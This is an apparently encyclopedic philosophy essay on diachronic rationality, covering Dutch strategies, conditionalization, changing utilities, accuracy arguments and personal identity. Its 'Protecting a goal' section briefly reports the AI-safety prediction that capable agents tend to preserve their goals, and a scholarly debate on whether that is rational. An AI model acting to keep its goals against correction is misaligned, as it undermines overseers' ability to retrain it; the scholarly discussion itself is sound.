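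To guarantee a profit, both exploiters must know in advance how the person may change. If the walker were going to raise her credence to 0.8 instead of lowering it to 0.4, a bookmaker who had sold her a ticket at 60p could not buy it back for less than she paid. The merchant can sell a switch on Monday without knowing about her change and wait to see whether she wants another, but then he has no guarantee of selling the second one.

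The argument therefore gives little support to a ban on unforeseen changes. If nobody could have predicted that Blandine would lose interest in the band, nobody could have designed trades to profit from it. The same is true of an unforeseen lapse from conditionalization. Skyrms addresses his argument to rules or strategies for changing one's credences, and Hedden describes a requirement that would fit the argument, though he prefers another view. This requirement allows a person to abandon her credences without evidence, but she may not plan or be disposed to do so at any time. It is a synchronic requirement, and one could impose the same on utilities.

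### Who counts the loss

The walker's earlier and later selves disagree about rain, but they agree that it is bad to be 10p poorer. So we can call the result a loss without deciding which is right about the weather.

A neutral standard is harder to find for utilities, because losses are measured by the same utilities that change. The drinker ranks the two drinks differently on Monday and Tuesday. She can count the result as a loss on both days only because she gets the drink she would have had anyway and on both days would rather have the 20 cents. If she had stopped caring about money by Tuesday, she would then see nothing wrong with having paid.

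So an exploiter needs something that the person values throughout the change, and usually there is something. But suppose her utilities reversed completely, so that she now prefers the second of two gambles whenever she used to prefer the first. Then no series of trades could leave her worse off by both her old standards and her new ones, so the argument would not apply to this most extreme violation of the fixed-utility requirement.

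This apparent advantage for the argument about credences is undermined by the fact that bets alone cannot establish whether the walker's credences or her utilities changed. Suppose that she did conditionalize, so her credence in rain after the forecast is 0.6, but that she came to value money two thirds as much as before if it rains and one and a half times as much if it stays dry. She now gives winnings if it rains a weight of 0.6 × 2/3 = 0.4, and winnings if it stays dry a weight of 0.4 × 3/2 = 0.6. She will sell the ticket for 40p, exactly as if her credence in rain had fallen to 0.4, and she will lose the same 10p. Anyone who takes exploitability by itself to prove irrationality has to condemn both changes. To condemn only one, they need a further reason why it matters which function changed, and they must be realists about both functions.

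### Seeing the trap in advance

The drinker knows on Monday that she will switch back on Tuesday, so she can save 20 cents by leaving her order alone. Arntzenius accepts that this might be wise but still finds such foreseeable reversals deeply worrying. He compares them to circular preferences, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Someone with those preferences may also pay for a series of swaps that returns her to where she started. She too can avoid the loss by refusing the first swap, but few people would conclude from this that her preferences are rational.

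The defence works only because the second offer depends on the first. If she never switches to coffee, the merchant has nothing to switch back. Hedden (2012), in *Consistency in Choice and Credence*, describes a version of the circular case, due to Tom Dougherty, in which each offer comes whether or not the person accepted the earlier ones. The drinks example can be changed in the same way. Suppose the woman has a juice and a coffee on order for Wednesday, and the merchant charges 10 cents for each switch, slightly less than it is worth to her when he offers it. On Monday he offers to change the juice to a coffee, and on Tuesday he will offer to change a coffee to a juice, whatever she did on Monday. She knows that she will accept on Tuesday. If she also accepts on Monday, she will end up with one of each, as she started, but 20 cents poorer. If she refuses on Monday, she will end up with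 two juices and be 10 cents poorer. By her Monday values, having a coffee in place of one of the juices is worth the extra 10 cents, so she accepts, knowing what will happen.

Foresight protects the walker no better. If the bookmaker will buy back only a ticket that she bought from him, she can see that she would lose 10p over the whole series and refuse to start. But if he will offer her 40p for a promise to pay £1 if it rains, whether or not she has made the earlier bets, her later sale is no reason to refuse the first two bets. Their payoffs add to those of the sale, and with a small bonus they have a positive expected value by her present credences.

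Dougherty also found a way to exploit people who prefer their pains to be in the past, as many do. Such a person may prefer a world with a long operation yesterday to one with a short operation tomorrow, though last week she preferred the opposite. So her utilities for worlds change as time passes. Dougherty showed that this change can affect what she does if she also dislikes risk, even though nobody can choose a past operation. The change would otherwise seem to make no difference to her actions, like the exponential discounter's preferences between worlds with different pasts.

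In his example, which Hedden retells, a coin toss has settled the woman's treatment. If it landed heads, she will have four hours of painful surgery on Tuesday and one hour on Thursday. If it landed tails, she will have none on Tuesday and three hours on Thursday. On Wednesday she will not remember whether she had surgery the day before. On Monday she can take a pill that shortens Thursday's surgery by 29 minutes if the coin landed heads and lengthens it by 31 minutes if it landed tails. She faces five hours of pain or three, and the pill narrows that gap by an hour while adding only a minute to the pain she expects, so she takes it. On Wednesday she faces one hour or three. A second pill adds 30 minutes if the coin landed heads and subtracts 30 if it landed tails. This also narrows the gap, so she takes it. Together the two pills give her one extra minute of pain however the coin landed.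 Knowing about the second pill in advance does not help, because the first reduces her risk on Monday whether or not she will take the second.

### Plans and predictions

The walker plans to depart from conditionalization, but most people who expect their values to change only predict it. They may think they are likely to become more conservative in middle age, but few have a policy of doing so. This difference matters for Skyrms's idea of two prices because, by her present credences, the walker is planning to sell a ticket for 40p when it will be worth 60p. Her plan can be criticized without any diachronic requirement, since it clashes with attitudes she holds at the same time, whereas predicting that one will do something foolish involves no such clash.

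Hedden points out that E may be a prediction that the person's own credence in H will have a certain value tomorrow. If E is the proposition that the walker's credence in rain will be 0.4 tomorrow, and her credence in rain given E is 0.6, the bookmaker can make the same three offers. Bas van Fraassen used this sort of strategy to argue for a principle called Reflection, which requires a person to adopt the credences she expects to have later.

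Reflection has absurd consequences. *Diachronic Rationality* (1992) discusses someone who considers how she will judge her driving after ten drinks. Reflection requires her to be sure now that if she is sure after ten drinks that she can drive safely, she will be right. She obviously should not be sure of this. Hedden adds the example of a person eating cereal who expects that in ten years she will be unsure what she had for breakfast today. She should not become unsure now, while looking at the bowl. Both people are open to a Dutch strategy, but neither has an irrational opinion about her driving or her breakfast.

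If a sure loss does not show that these people are irrational, it is not clear why it should show that the walker is. Rachael Briggs proposed what she called a suppositional test to separate the Dutch strategies we should find compelling, including the one for conditionalization, from those we can ignore, including the one for Reflection. *Diachronic Dutch book arguments* rejects the test, arguing that it sets too high a standard for coherence and misclassifies some cases of self-doubt. Whatever the right test is, a woman who expects her taste in drinks to reverse seems closer to the person who expects to get drunk than to the walker with her plan. She may wish she were not going to change, and may take precautions against it.

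### The nobleman's donations

Hedden's most vivid case of changing values involves large sums of money and no exploiter. He adapts it from a story of Derek Parfit's in which a young Russian nobleman extracts a promise from his wife. In Hedden's version, the nobleman is twenty and a fervent leftist, and he knows that by middle age he will be an equally fervent rightist. He will inherit $100,000 at sixty. He can sign a binding contract now that will send $50,000 of it to left-wing causes, and at sixty he will be able to give $50,000 to right-wing causes whatever he signed in his youth. The two donations would cancel each other out. He ranks the four possible results as follows:

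| | No donation to the right at sixty | Donation to the right at sixty |
|---|---|---|
| Donation to the left at twenty | Best at twenty, worst at sixty | Third at both ages |
| No donation to the left at twenty | Second at both ages | Worst at twenty, best at sixty |

At twenty he prefers to sign, whatever he will do later, and at sixty he prefers to give to the right, whatever he did earlier. If he follows his preferences each time, he gives away the whole inheritance to no effect, although at both ages he would rather have made neither donation. Hedden calls such a series of acts a *tragic sequence*, meaning that the person prefers some other available series to it at every point.

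It seems natural to infer that preferences which lead to tragic sequences are irrational. Hedden tries to supply the missing step in a discussion he later published as *Options and Diachronic Tragedy* (2013). Suppose preferences are irrational if they can put a person in a position where, whatever he does, he does something he ought not to do given those preferences. The nobleman seems to be in that position, because he ought to sign at twenty and he ought to give at sixty, but he ought not to do both.

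Hedden answers that the last "ought" makes no sense. What a person rationally ought to do depends on his options, and Hedden argues that an option must be something the person can do, believes to be wholly under his control, and has as an option because of his present beliefs and desires alone. A hiker who could ford a swollen creek, but seriously doubts it, is not irrational to look for another crossing. Hedden thinks that only present decisions meet all three conditions. At twenty the nobleman can decide to sign, or to sign now and give nothing later, but he cannot make the decision he will face at sixty. The pair of donations was never an option for him, so there is no fact about whether he ought to have chosen it.

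This leaves room to criticize a nobleman in some cases. If he believes at twenty that he can bind his older self, he should decide to give to the left now and never to the right. He decides badly if he signs and leaves the second question for later. But he may make that decision in good faith and then reopen the question at sixty, or he may believe from the start that nothing he decides now will affect his older self. In both cases he can complete the tragic sequence without making an irrational decision. Hedden also mentions a different diagnosis, suggested by the work of Michael Bratman and Christine Korsgaard among others, that rationality requires the ability to bind oneself. That would fault the nobleman for lacking self-control, not for changing his politics.

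One might object that Hedden's account of options is too permissive, since it also protects circular preferences from the same argument. He accepts this and condemns circular preferences on other grounds. If a person prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, there cannot be more reason to want the preferred option in all three cases, because "more reason than" cannot be circular. No similar criticism applies to the nobleman, whose preferences at each age are coherent.

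A tragic sequence can also arise when preferences never change. Suppose Satan has cut an apple into infinitely many slices and offers them to a woman one at a time, each more quickly than the last. She wants as much apple as possible, but she will go to Hell if she eats infinitely many slices. Eating any one slice gives her more apple and never makes the difference between a finite number and an infinite one, so she has reason to eat each slice. If she eats them all, she goes to Hell. Her preferences are hard to fault. Hedden notes that philosophers have been reluctant to call them irrational, or to condemn changing preferences because of cases like the nobleman's, though many accept the parallel argument against people who fail to conditionalize.

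Lenman reports that Hedden's book compares stable intentions to a good memory, which is useful to have but not irrational to lack. Lenman objects that practical reason is concerned with things that take time. A flourishing life, as Aristotle understood it, is a state that nobody could have for just a moment. If that is right, the nobleman's conduct over forty years is open to criticism even if none of his decisions was at fault. But a criticism of his life as a whole need not be a criticism of his change of politics, since he could have changed his mind and kept his money.

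### Two people with one bank account

David Christensen objected in 1991 that the Dutch strategy argument would prove too much. In his example, which Easwaran and Stern quote in full in *Diachronic and Interpersonal Coherence*, his credence in rain is 25% and his wife's is 50%. A bookmaker sells him a bet that costs him $3 if it rains and wins him $1 if it doesn't, and sells her a bet that wins her $2 if it rains and costs her $2 if it doesn't. Each bet is fair by the credences of the person who takes it, but the couple together lose $1 whether or not it rains. Yet nobody thinks that married people must have the same credence in rain. Christensen argued that if the couple's loss does not show that they were irrational to disagree, the walker's loss does not show that she was irrational to change her mind.

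Hedden makes a similar point. Both the walker's bets and the nobleman's donations have the structure of a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each of two prisoners does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both betray than if both keep quiet. Prisoners who betray each other need not be irrational, separately or together. To judge two stages of one person differently, a defender of the Dutch strategy argument has to assume that one's other stages have a special standing, which Hedden denies.

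One can also run Christensen's argument in reverse. Darrell Rowbottom, following Donald Gillies, finds it plainly irrational for a couple to go on losing joint funds in this way when they could easily talk to each other first. Easwaran and Stern mostly side with him. They hold that the members of any group, whether people or stages of a person, are under rational pressure to have coherent credences to the extent that they share some value and can coordinate their pursuit of it. The couple in the car park can disagree about rain without a problem. Once they are buying dinner, the disagreement may leave them with strawberries for a picnic and meat for a roast by the fire, so they should either settle on a credence or buy something that suits any weather, such as pasta.

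Other examples separate the two conditions. Paul and Mitch are politicians in the same party. Paul's credence that the stock market will rise is 2/3, and Mitch's is 1/3. Paul does something that gains the party one point in the polls if the market rises and loses it two if the market falls. Mitch does something that gains it one point if the market falls and loses it two if the market rises. The party loses a point either way, so they should have talked first. Paul and Nancy, who belongs to the rival party, could cause Paul's party the same loss without being irrational, because Nancy does not share his aim. So could Paul and Sheldon, a donor who shares the aim but cannot legally coordinate with him.

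On this view, conditionalization is not a universal requirement. A person with a failing memory may be in Sheldon's position with respect to her earlier stages. But the walker's stages usually meet both conditions, since they want the same money and the later one remembers what the earlier one thought and did. Hedden remarks that the two stages in the Dutch strategy disagree about how to promote interests they share. He does not think this matters, but on Easwaran and Stern's account the shared interests are one of the two conditions that make the disagreement a fault.

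The more a person's utilities change, the less her earlier and later stages have in common, and the weaker the pressure on them to cohere. Easwaran and Stern mention Saul, whose values alter drastically on the road to Damascus and who may reasonably see his earlier self as a competitor. The argument from exploitation is therefore weaker for utilities than for credences, and it is weakest against the largest changes in utilities.

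Some common ground usually remains, as it does for the nobleman, who at both ages would rather keep his money than see two donations cancel out. That gives his stages a reason to coordinate, for example by signing a contract at twenty that rules out both donations, but it does not obviously give them a reason to have the same politics. Easwaran and Stern consider a similar suggestion about credences, that Paul and Mitch need only a joint plan of action. They reply that the two politicians cannot foresee every choice they will face, so they need to agree on how much potential gain justifies a given risk of loss, which a shared credence function would determine. By the same reasoning, the nobleman might do well to act at both ages on a single set of utilities. But those utilities would be a compromise between his two outlooks, and would differ as much from his utilities at twenty as from those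 he will have at sixty.

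## Arguments from expected accuracy and expected value

The walker can find fault with her plan without appealing to a bookmaker. Before the forecast, she can ask which later credences she should want to have, given what she thinks now. A woman whose values may change can ask the same about her later utilities. In both cases, a calculation favours staying in line with one's present attitudes.

### Choosing a later credence

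Suppose the walker wants her credences to be accurate, meaning close to the truth. A common measure of inaccuracy is squared error. If her credence in rain is x, her error is (1 − x)² if it rains and x² if it stays dry. As in the bookmaker's example, she has a credence of 0.5 in E, that the forecast will announce showers, and P0(H given E) = 0.6, where H is rain. By her present credences, holding 0.6 after E has an expected squared error of

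0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24,

and holding 0.4 has an expected squared error of

0.6 × 0.6² + 0.4 × 0.4² = 0.28.

Given E, the squared error she expects from holding credence x is 0.24 + (x − 0.6)², which is lowest at x = 0.6. Planning to hold 0.4 instead adds 0.04 to that error, and because her credence in E is 0.5, it adds 0.02 to the error she expects overall.

Greaves and Wallace (2006) proved the general result in *Justifying conditionalisation*. They consider a person who will learn exactly one of several propositions, E1, E2 and so on, and who chooses a plan that assigns a new credence function to each. The plan to conditionalize has a lower expected inaccuracy, by her present credences, than any plan that departs from it on evidence she thinks possible. This is because her expected inaccuracy for a plan is a sum with one part for each proposition she might learn. The part for E1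 is weighted by her credences given E1, and the credence function with the lowest expected inaccuracy under those weights is the one that matches them.

That last step assumes that the measure of inaccuracy is *strictly proper*, which means that expected inaccuracy, calculated with any probability function, is lower for that function than for any other credence function. Squared error has this property, but the plain distance between a credence and the truth does not. After E, the walker's expected distance from the truth would be 0.6(1 − x) + 0.4x, which is smallest when x is 1. On that measure, someone who thinks rain 60% likely would minimize expected inaccuracy by being certain of it.

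The same argument can use practical value in place of accuracy. Pettigrew and Briggs (2018), in *An Accuracy-Dominance Argument for Conditionalization*, credit this version to Peter Brown, who in 1976 valued a plan by the choices it would lead to. A bad plan sometimes does no harm. If the forecast is for showers, the walker will take her umbrella whether her credence in rain is 0.6 or 0.4. But if someone then offers her a ticket for 50p that pays £1 if it rains, she will buy it with a credence of 0.6 and turn it down with a credence of 0.4. By her present credences given E, buying it has an expected gain of 10p. Brown showed that conditionalizing never does worse in expectation than another plan, and that for every other plan there is some set of options on which conditionalizing does better.

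Both versions assume that people should maximize expected value. Some decision theorists also allow people to give extra weight to the worst cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) reports Catrin Campbell-Moore and Bernhard Salow's result that, for such people, the counterpart of Greaves and Wallace's argument supports a different rule for updating.

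### Better in every world

Pettigrew and Briggs wanted an argument that does not evaluate plans by the walker's present credences. They measure the inaccuracy of her credences before the forecast and of her planned credences after it, and add the two. They argue that if she does not plan to conditionalize, some other pair of credences and plan has a lower total inaccuracy in every possible world.

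A simplified version of the walker's case shows how this can happen. Count the squared errors of four credences: those she has on waking in "showers announced, rain", "showers announced, dry" and "no showers announced", and the one she plans to have in rain if the forecast announces showers. (If it doesn't, count only the first three.) Her credences on waking are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, and her planned credence is 0.4. Compare someone who starts with 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5 and plans to have 0.5:

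| Total squared error | Showers announced, rain | Showers announced, dry | No showers announced |
|---|---|---|---|
| The walker | 1.14 | 1.14 | 0.38 |
| The alternative | 1.125 | 1.125 | 0.375 |

The alternative is more accurate whatever happens, and it is a conditionalizing pair, since 0.25/0.5 = 0.5. It also differs from the walker's pair at both times. So the argument supports a requirement on the wide reading, because it counts against her combination of credences and plan but does not show that she should keep the credences and change the plan.

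The theorem needed repair because the usual definition of conditionalization places no limit on what a person may plan to believe on learning evidence to which she gives a credence of 0. Nielsen (2021), in *Accuracy-Dominance and Conditionalization*, describes someone who plans, on learning that one world is actual, to become certain that another is. She counts as conditionalizing, but a different plan would make her more accurate in one world and no less accurate in the others. Nielsen restored the argument by adding the requirement that a person plan to be certain of whatever she learns. Pettigrew (2020) extended the argument to people who may become certain of something false.

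Adding the two scores is a further assumption. Pettigrew and Briggs point out that the scores could have different weights, since a person may care less about her later accuracy than her present accuracy. But both weights must be positive, because someone who cared nothing about her accuracy tomorrow could plan to believe anything then, and no alternative would score better than her plan in every world.

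### Choosing later values

Now suppose a woman values only happiness. Tomorrow she will choose between a teaching job that would bring her 10 units of happiness and £30,000 a year, and a banking job that would bring her 2 units and £80,000. She will teach if she keeps her values, but go into banking if she wakes up valuing only money. The change in values would therefore be a loss of 8 units of happiness by her present values, but a gain of £50,000 a year by her later ones.

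Whatever the details of the case, if a person's later self has her present utilities and has conditionalized on whatever she has learned, she will pick the option that is best by those utilities given that evidence. A later self with other utilities can at most do equally well by the person's present utilities. And if the new utilities are not just the old ones on a new scale, the two later selves will rank some pair of gambles in opposite orders (unless one of them is indifferent to everything). This is Brown's argument with utilities varied instead of credences. So when a person is only making plans, she has the same kind of reason to want her utilities to stay fixed as to want her credences to follow the evidence.

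The calculation includes only the effects her values will have through her choices, but a change of values can have other effects. Suppose coming to value money would also cure her long-standing boredom, making her 9 units happier. By her present values, she should then welcome the change, even though it will lead her to take the worse job.

Preventing a change may also mean giving up happiness. If she could keep her values by giving up 3 units, she should do so, since she would end up with 7 instead of 2. If it would take 9 units, she should let the change happen. She would still be irrational under the fixed-utility requirement, since her utilities change, though she would have chosen correctly by her expected value calculation. She has a reason today to prevent the change, but other reasons can outweigh it. People who never see a change coming have no chance to act on such a reason, so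 by this calculation Blandine, who simply lost interest in the band, made no mistake.

### Protecting a goal

Some writers on artificial intelligence use the same reasoning to predict what a capable agent would do. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) credits Steve Omohundro and Nick Bostrom with the idea that agents with very different final goals would tend to preserve them, because an agent is more likely to reach a goal if its future versions still pursue it.

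Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, deny that rationality about means requires people to keep their goals. In their example, Ronya's goal is to eat cake whenever someone presents it to her. On Monday night she decides to abandon the goal, and on Tuesday she declines a slice. They argue that she never failed to take a required means to a goal she had at the time, because she passed up no cake until after she had abandoned the goal.

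A critic in an online discussion of the paper adapts another of its examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days, and she knows that she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a button on the first day. The critic says that she is irrational when she decides not to press it, because she still wants a blue wall and keeping the goal is a necessary means to it. Southan and colleagues anticipated this objection and hold that a person can rationally set herself up to fail at a goal that she will no longer have when the failure comes. The critic answers that the irrationality lies in not taking the necessary means, regardless of when the failure comes.

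Expected utility theory supports the critic if what Marian values is the wall's being blue. On the first day, she prefers worlds where the wall ends up blue to worlds where it doesn't, so she should press the button if doing so has no downside.

Ronya, however, may want cake on Tuesday only if she still has a taste for it then, and may value having both the taste and the cake no more than having neither. In that case she loses nothing by dropping the goal. But she has kept the same utilities for worlds, like the fruit-eater who loses her taste for bananas, so this version of her case is not an exception to the fixed-utility requirement.

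Southan accepts in the discussion that keeping a goal usually helps a person achieve it, and denies only that abandoning it is irrational. If the critic is right, Marian does make a mistake in some cases, but she makes it on the first day, when she doesn't press the button. On the second day she no longer wants a blue wall, and the argument gives her no reason to start wanting one again.

### Why carry out the plan?

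The accuracy argument has the same gap. Greaves and Wallace compare plans that a person might make before the evidence arrives. Suppose the forecast has announced showers and the walker, whatever she planned, now has a credence of 0.4 in rain. By this credence, staying at 0.4 has an expected squared error of

0.4 × 0.6² + 0.6 × 0.4² = 0.24,

and moving to 0.6 has an expected squared error of 0.28. These are the figures from before the forecast with their places exchanged. Strict propriety guarantees something of the sort, because it makes every coherent credence function recommend itself. So the expected accuracy argument tells the earlier stage to plan on 0.6, and it tells the later stage to stay where she is. The job-seeker is in the same position. On Monday her values favour a self who will teach, and on Tuesday they favour the self who has gone into banking.

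Pettigrew and Briggs consider two ways to close the gap. One is a principle Sarah Paul calls Diachronic Continence, under which a person should not abandon a plan unless something has happened that she did not allow for when she made it. Together with Greaves and Wallace's result, this principle would oblige the walker to conditionalize. It would equally oblige someone who had resolved to go on valuing happiness to keep valuing it. But it applies only to people who have made such a plan, and few people make plans about their basic values. It is also a diachronic requirement, so it will not persuade Hedden.

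The other way is for the person's later stage to use her earlier stage's credences when deciding what to believe. Hannes Leitgeb and Pettigrew proposed in 2010 that a person who has learned E should choose the credences that do best by her old credence function, counting only the worlds where E is true. By that standard 0.6 beats 0.4 again. In *Reviving an old argument for Conditionalization* (2023), Pettigrew says he gave up this argument for a time but has returned to it. Dmitri Gallow reaches the same result by counting all the worlds but changing what the person values. Once she has learned E, every credence function gets the same neutral score in worlds where E is false. Curiously, this argument for conditionalization relies on a change in epistemic values, though only for worlds she has ruled out.

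Pettigrew and Briggs doubt that the agent has to consult her old credences at the later stage, because she formed them without E. Excluding the worlds where E is false accounts for the missing evidence, but it does not explain why she should still trust her old opinions about the remaining worlds when she now has different ones. Similarly, if a job-seeker is told on Tuesday to choose her values by the utilities she had on Monday, she will choose Monday's utilities, but the instruction presupposes that those utilities have authority over her.

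The ability to bind oneself would not settle the matter either. In *Binding and Its Consequences*, Meacham distinguishes two forms of this ability. A person may have an extra option, such as signing a contract on Monday that commits her to teaching and leaves her nothing to decide on Tuesday. Or she may have the willpower to carry out whatever she plans. Meacham observes that such willpower can't help someone who always follows decision theory, because she could not carry out a plan that decision theory opposed when the time came. To teach on Tuesday, the job-seeker would have to act against the values she has by then. Contracts and willpower may be useful to her on Monday, but neither explains why she would be irrational to go into banking on Tuesday without them.

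Pettigrew and Briggs think their argument applies to the credences a person actually has at two times, and not only to her plans, because it is better to be more accurate over a lifetime than less. They read the resulting requirement as wide-scope. To explain why the narrow-scope reading does not follow, they describe someone who buys cinema tickets on Saturday morning, changes her mind, and sells them to a friend that afternoon for slightly less. She would certainly have had more money if she had done neither. Yet each choice seemed best to her when she made it, and they see nothing irrational in changing one's mind.

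The example seems to support a stronger conclusion than Pettigrew and Briggs draw. If making a pair of choices that guarantees a loss of money need not be irrational, then having a pair of credences that guarantees a loss of accuracy may not be irrational either, even on the wide reading. They acknowledge that a sceptic could insist that only accuracy at a time matters, and they are not sure how to settle the dispute.

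### Truth as a common standard

Credences have an advantage here because later events can show which of two credences was more accurate. If it rains, a credence of 0.6 has a squared error of 0.16 and a credence of 0.4 has a squared error of 0.36, and the walker has to accept that result whichever credence she held. The job-seeker can agree on both days that banking brings 2 units of happiness and £80,000 a year. She still ranks the jobs differently, and no later event will show which ranking was accurate.

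This is why one can add up the walker's errors at different times and treat the total as something both stages want to reduce. Adding the value of a job by Monday's utilities to its value by Tuesday's would require an exchange rate between happiness and money, which the woman's utilities on either day do not supply. So Pettigrew and Briggs's argument has no direct counterpart for utilities. The closest analogue is a series of choices that is worse by both sets of values, like the nobleman's two donations.

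But a shared standard of accuracy doesn't settle in advance which stage is right. Before the weather is known, a stage with a credence of 0.6 and a stage with a credence of 0.4 each expect to be the more accurate. A guaranteed loss of accuracy over time also doesn't show that each stage has gone wrong. Suppose the person who expects to misjudge her driving after ten drinks has a sober credence of 0.1 that she could drive safely then, and that her later credence will be 1. Her total squared error will be 0.81 if she could drive safely and 1.01 if she couldn't. With a credence of 0.55 at both times, the totals would be 0.405 and 0.605. She would be more accurate overall either way, but nobody would advise her to raise her sober credence to 0.55.

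Her case follows from a theorem of Pettigrew's, reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. If a person's present credence function is not a weighted average of those she might have later, then some other present function and other later ones would have been certain to be more accurate in total. The theorem does not show which of her credences are at fault, but in this case the later one clearly is.

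Anyone who faults the walker has to say what is wrong with her later credence of 0.4 in particular. A natural answer is that nothing she learned supports it. She still knows everything she knew on waking, and she has also learned what the forecast announced. Given that forecast, her earlier opinions about how forecasts relate to rain led to 0.6. If there is a single rational prior, as Hedden believes, and it gives 0.6, then 0.4 is irrational whatever she used to think. But if several priors are rational, one of them may give 0.4, and a woman who had always had that prior would be blameless. The walker would then have moved from one permissible opinion to another. Considerations of truth give no reason in advance to prefer either prior, so they cannot explain why she had to keep the one she started with. In this respect she is no worse off than someone who moves from one permissible set of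 values to another.

### Reflection for beliefs and desires

A person can also look to her later attitudes for guidance about her present ones. For credences this is van Fraassen's Reflection, whose exact form is

P0(H given that P1(H) = x) = x.

It follows that her present credence should equal the average of the credences she might have later, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. Suppose the walker's credence in rain is 0.1 if the forecast does not announce showers. Her present credence in rain is then 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.35. If she will conditionalize, this is also the average of her later credences. If she will instead move to 0.4 on hearing of showers, the average is 0.25.

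*Desire Reflection*, which *No Regrets* presents as the counterpart for desires, says that the present desirability of anything should equal the expected value of its later desirability:

D0(A) = E0(D1(A)).

Arntzenius needs only a weaker principle, *Weak Desire Reflection*, which says that conditionalizing on evidence should not by itself produce a violation of the stronger one. He defends it by imagining a friend who started with the same credences and utilities as you and has since learned more. The friend isn't allowed to tell you what she has learned but can advise you what to do, and surely you should take her advice. A future self who differs from you only in having learned more is like this friend, so your present assessment of your options should match what you expect hers to be.

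The umbrella example shows how conditionalization and fixed utilities together produce this match. Leaving the umbrella at home is worth 10 if it stays dry and 0 if it rains, so at a credence of 0.35 it has an expected utility of 6.5. After a forecast of showers it will have an expected utility of 4, and after any other forecast 9. The average of 4 and 9 is 6.5. In general, if the utilities u stay fixed and what she does has no bearing on which state s obtains or which evidence E she gets,

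Σ P0(E) · Σ P0(s given E) · u(A, s) = Σ P0(s) · u(A, s),

where the outer sum on the left runs over the possible pieces of evidence and the other sums run over the states. The left side is the expected value of the act's later expected utility, and the right side is its expected utility now.

If either requirement fails, the match can fail too. Suppose the walker keeps her utilities but moves her credence to 0.4 after a forecast of showers. Leaving the umbrella will then be worth 6 to her, and the average rises to 7.5. Or suppose she conditionalizes, but a forecast of showers would make her mind a soaking less, so that the value of a wet walk rises from 0 to 5. Leaving the umbrella will be worth 7 to her after that forecast, and the average rises to 8.

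The condition that her act has no bearing on the state matters in *Newcomb's problem*. Mary can take an opaque box, or take it together with a second box that contains $1. A predictor who is right 90% of the time has put $10 in the opaque box if he predicted that she would take it alone. Under evidential decision theory, which treats acts as evidence about what is in the box, taking the opaque box alone is worth $9 and taking both is worth $2. Yet Mary knows that, whatever the opaque box contains, she will wish she had taken both once she sees inside. Arntzenius concludes that evidential decision theory violates the weak principle, and that causal decision theory, which evaluates acts only by what they cause, satisfies it.

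Schwarz replies in the blog post *Desire Reflection* (2008) that the same pattern can arise without a predictor. Suppose that a $1 ticket gives Mary an even chance of winning $1,000 and that she has almost no chance of winning without one. She should buy it. Later, after forgetting whether she bought it, she learns whether she won. Either way, she will hope she didn't buy it, since she would then have an extra dollar. Schwarz therefore rejects the averaging principle for desires and keeps one with the form of van Fraassen's, on which the desirability of A, given that its later desirability will be x, should be x. His objection doesn't apply to the walker, who hears the forecast before she acts and can't change the weather.

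The weak principle does not support the fixed-utility requirement, because Arntzenius stipulates that the friend shares your utilities. If the friend had come to care about money while you cared about happiness, you would have little reason to follow her advice to go into banking, however much she had learned. Schwarz similarly finds his own principle plausible only when desires change in response to relevant evidence, and not because of a knock on the head.

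The unrestricted principle rules out some changes of utilities, including the woman's foreseen change from wanting coffee to wanting juice, but it allows others. Suppose she is indifferent on Monday between coffee and juice for Wednesday, and thinks it equally likely that on Tuesday she will value the coffee at 10 cents more than the juice or at 10 cents less. The average of the possible differences is 0, which matches her indifference on Monday, so she satisfies Desire Reflection even though her utilities are sure to change.

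The principle also leaves open which attitudes should change. Hedden's nobleman could satisfy it by remaining a leftist all his life, or by becoming a rightist at twenty, as soon as he foresees that he will be one at sixty. The argument for protecting one's goals gives him a reason to remain a leftist. He would have a reason to become a rightist at twenty if he treated his later values like the opinions of a better-informed friend, but he has grounds to do that only if he thinks that something he will learn by sixty supports those values.

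## Puzzle cases about who is the same person

In the examples so far, it has been obvious which earlier and later stages belong to the same person. The woman who hears the forecast is the woman who woke up that morning, and the man who inherits at sixty is the man who could sign a contract at twenty. Philosophers of personal identity have invented cases in which this is much less obvious, and Hedden uses one of them to argue that rationality makes no demands on a person over time.

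### Picking out the same subject twice

Conditionalization relates two credence functions, P0 and P1, so applying it requires knowing whose they are. To connect the subjects who hold them, Meacham represents a subject at a moment by a world, a time and an individual, and supposes that some of these subjects are *epistemic successors* of others. A successor exists in the same world at the next moment, but need not be the same individual. The earlier subject is her *predecessor*. Two subjects are epistemically continuous if a chain of steps to successors or predecessors leads from one to the other. The walker at breakfast is the successor of the walker on waking, which is why P1 has to match P0 given E.

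For the sake of examples, Meacham assumes that a person's successor is ordinarily the same individual a moment later. If one person divides into two, both are successors of the original, and if two people merge, the resulting person is a successor of both. Someone who came into existence fully formed would have no predecessor. Meacham thinks conditionalization would rightly place no constraint on her credences, since there would be no earlier credences for them to cohere with.

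We need this relation even if we use a fixed prior instead of yesterday's credences because, as Meacham notes, calling the prior fixed already assumes that the same subject has it at different times. The exception is a view on which only one prior is rational for anybody, since then it doesn't matter which earlier person was the same subject. The fixed-utility requirement also needs the relation, unless everyone ought to have the same utilities, because we have to know which earlier person's utilities the walker must keep.

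### Double teletransportation

Hedden describes a woman named Pre who steps into a teletransporter in New York. The machine scans her body and, at the moment it vaporizes her, produces two exact physical and mental duplicates, Lefty in Los Angeles and Righty in San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether Pre is the same person as Lefty, Righty, both, or neither.

Suppose that Pre's credence in rain in New York, given a forecast of showers, was 0.6, and that the first thing Lefty sees in Los Angeles is such a forecast for New York. If Lefty is Pre, conditionalization requires her credence in rain to be 0.6. If she is a new person, she could comply by updating any rationally permissible prior on all her present evidence, which might give 0.4. So we would have to find the correct theory of personal identity before we could work out how confident Lefty should be that it will rain.

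Hedden finds this implausible because he thinks only Lefty's evidence bears on what she should believe. He concludes that rational requirements should be impersonal, meaning that they should not refer to who is identical to whom. Lefty will presumably start with Pre's opinions, but the question is whether she ought to keep them.

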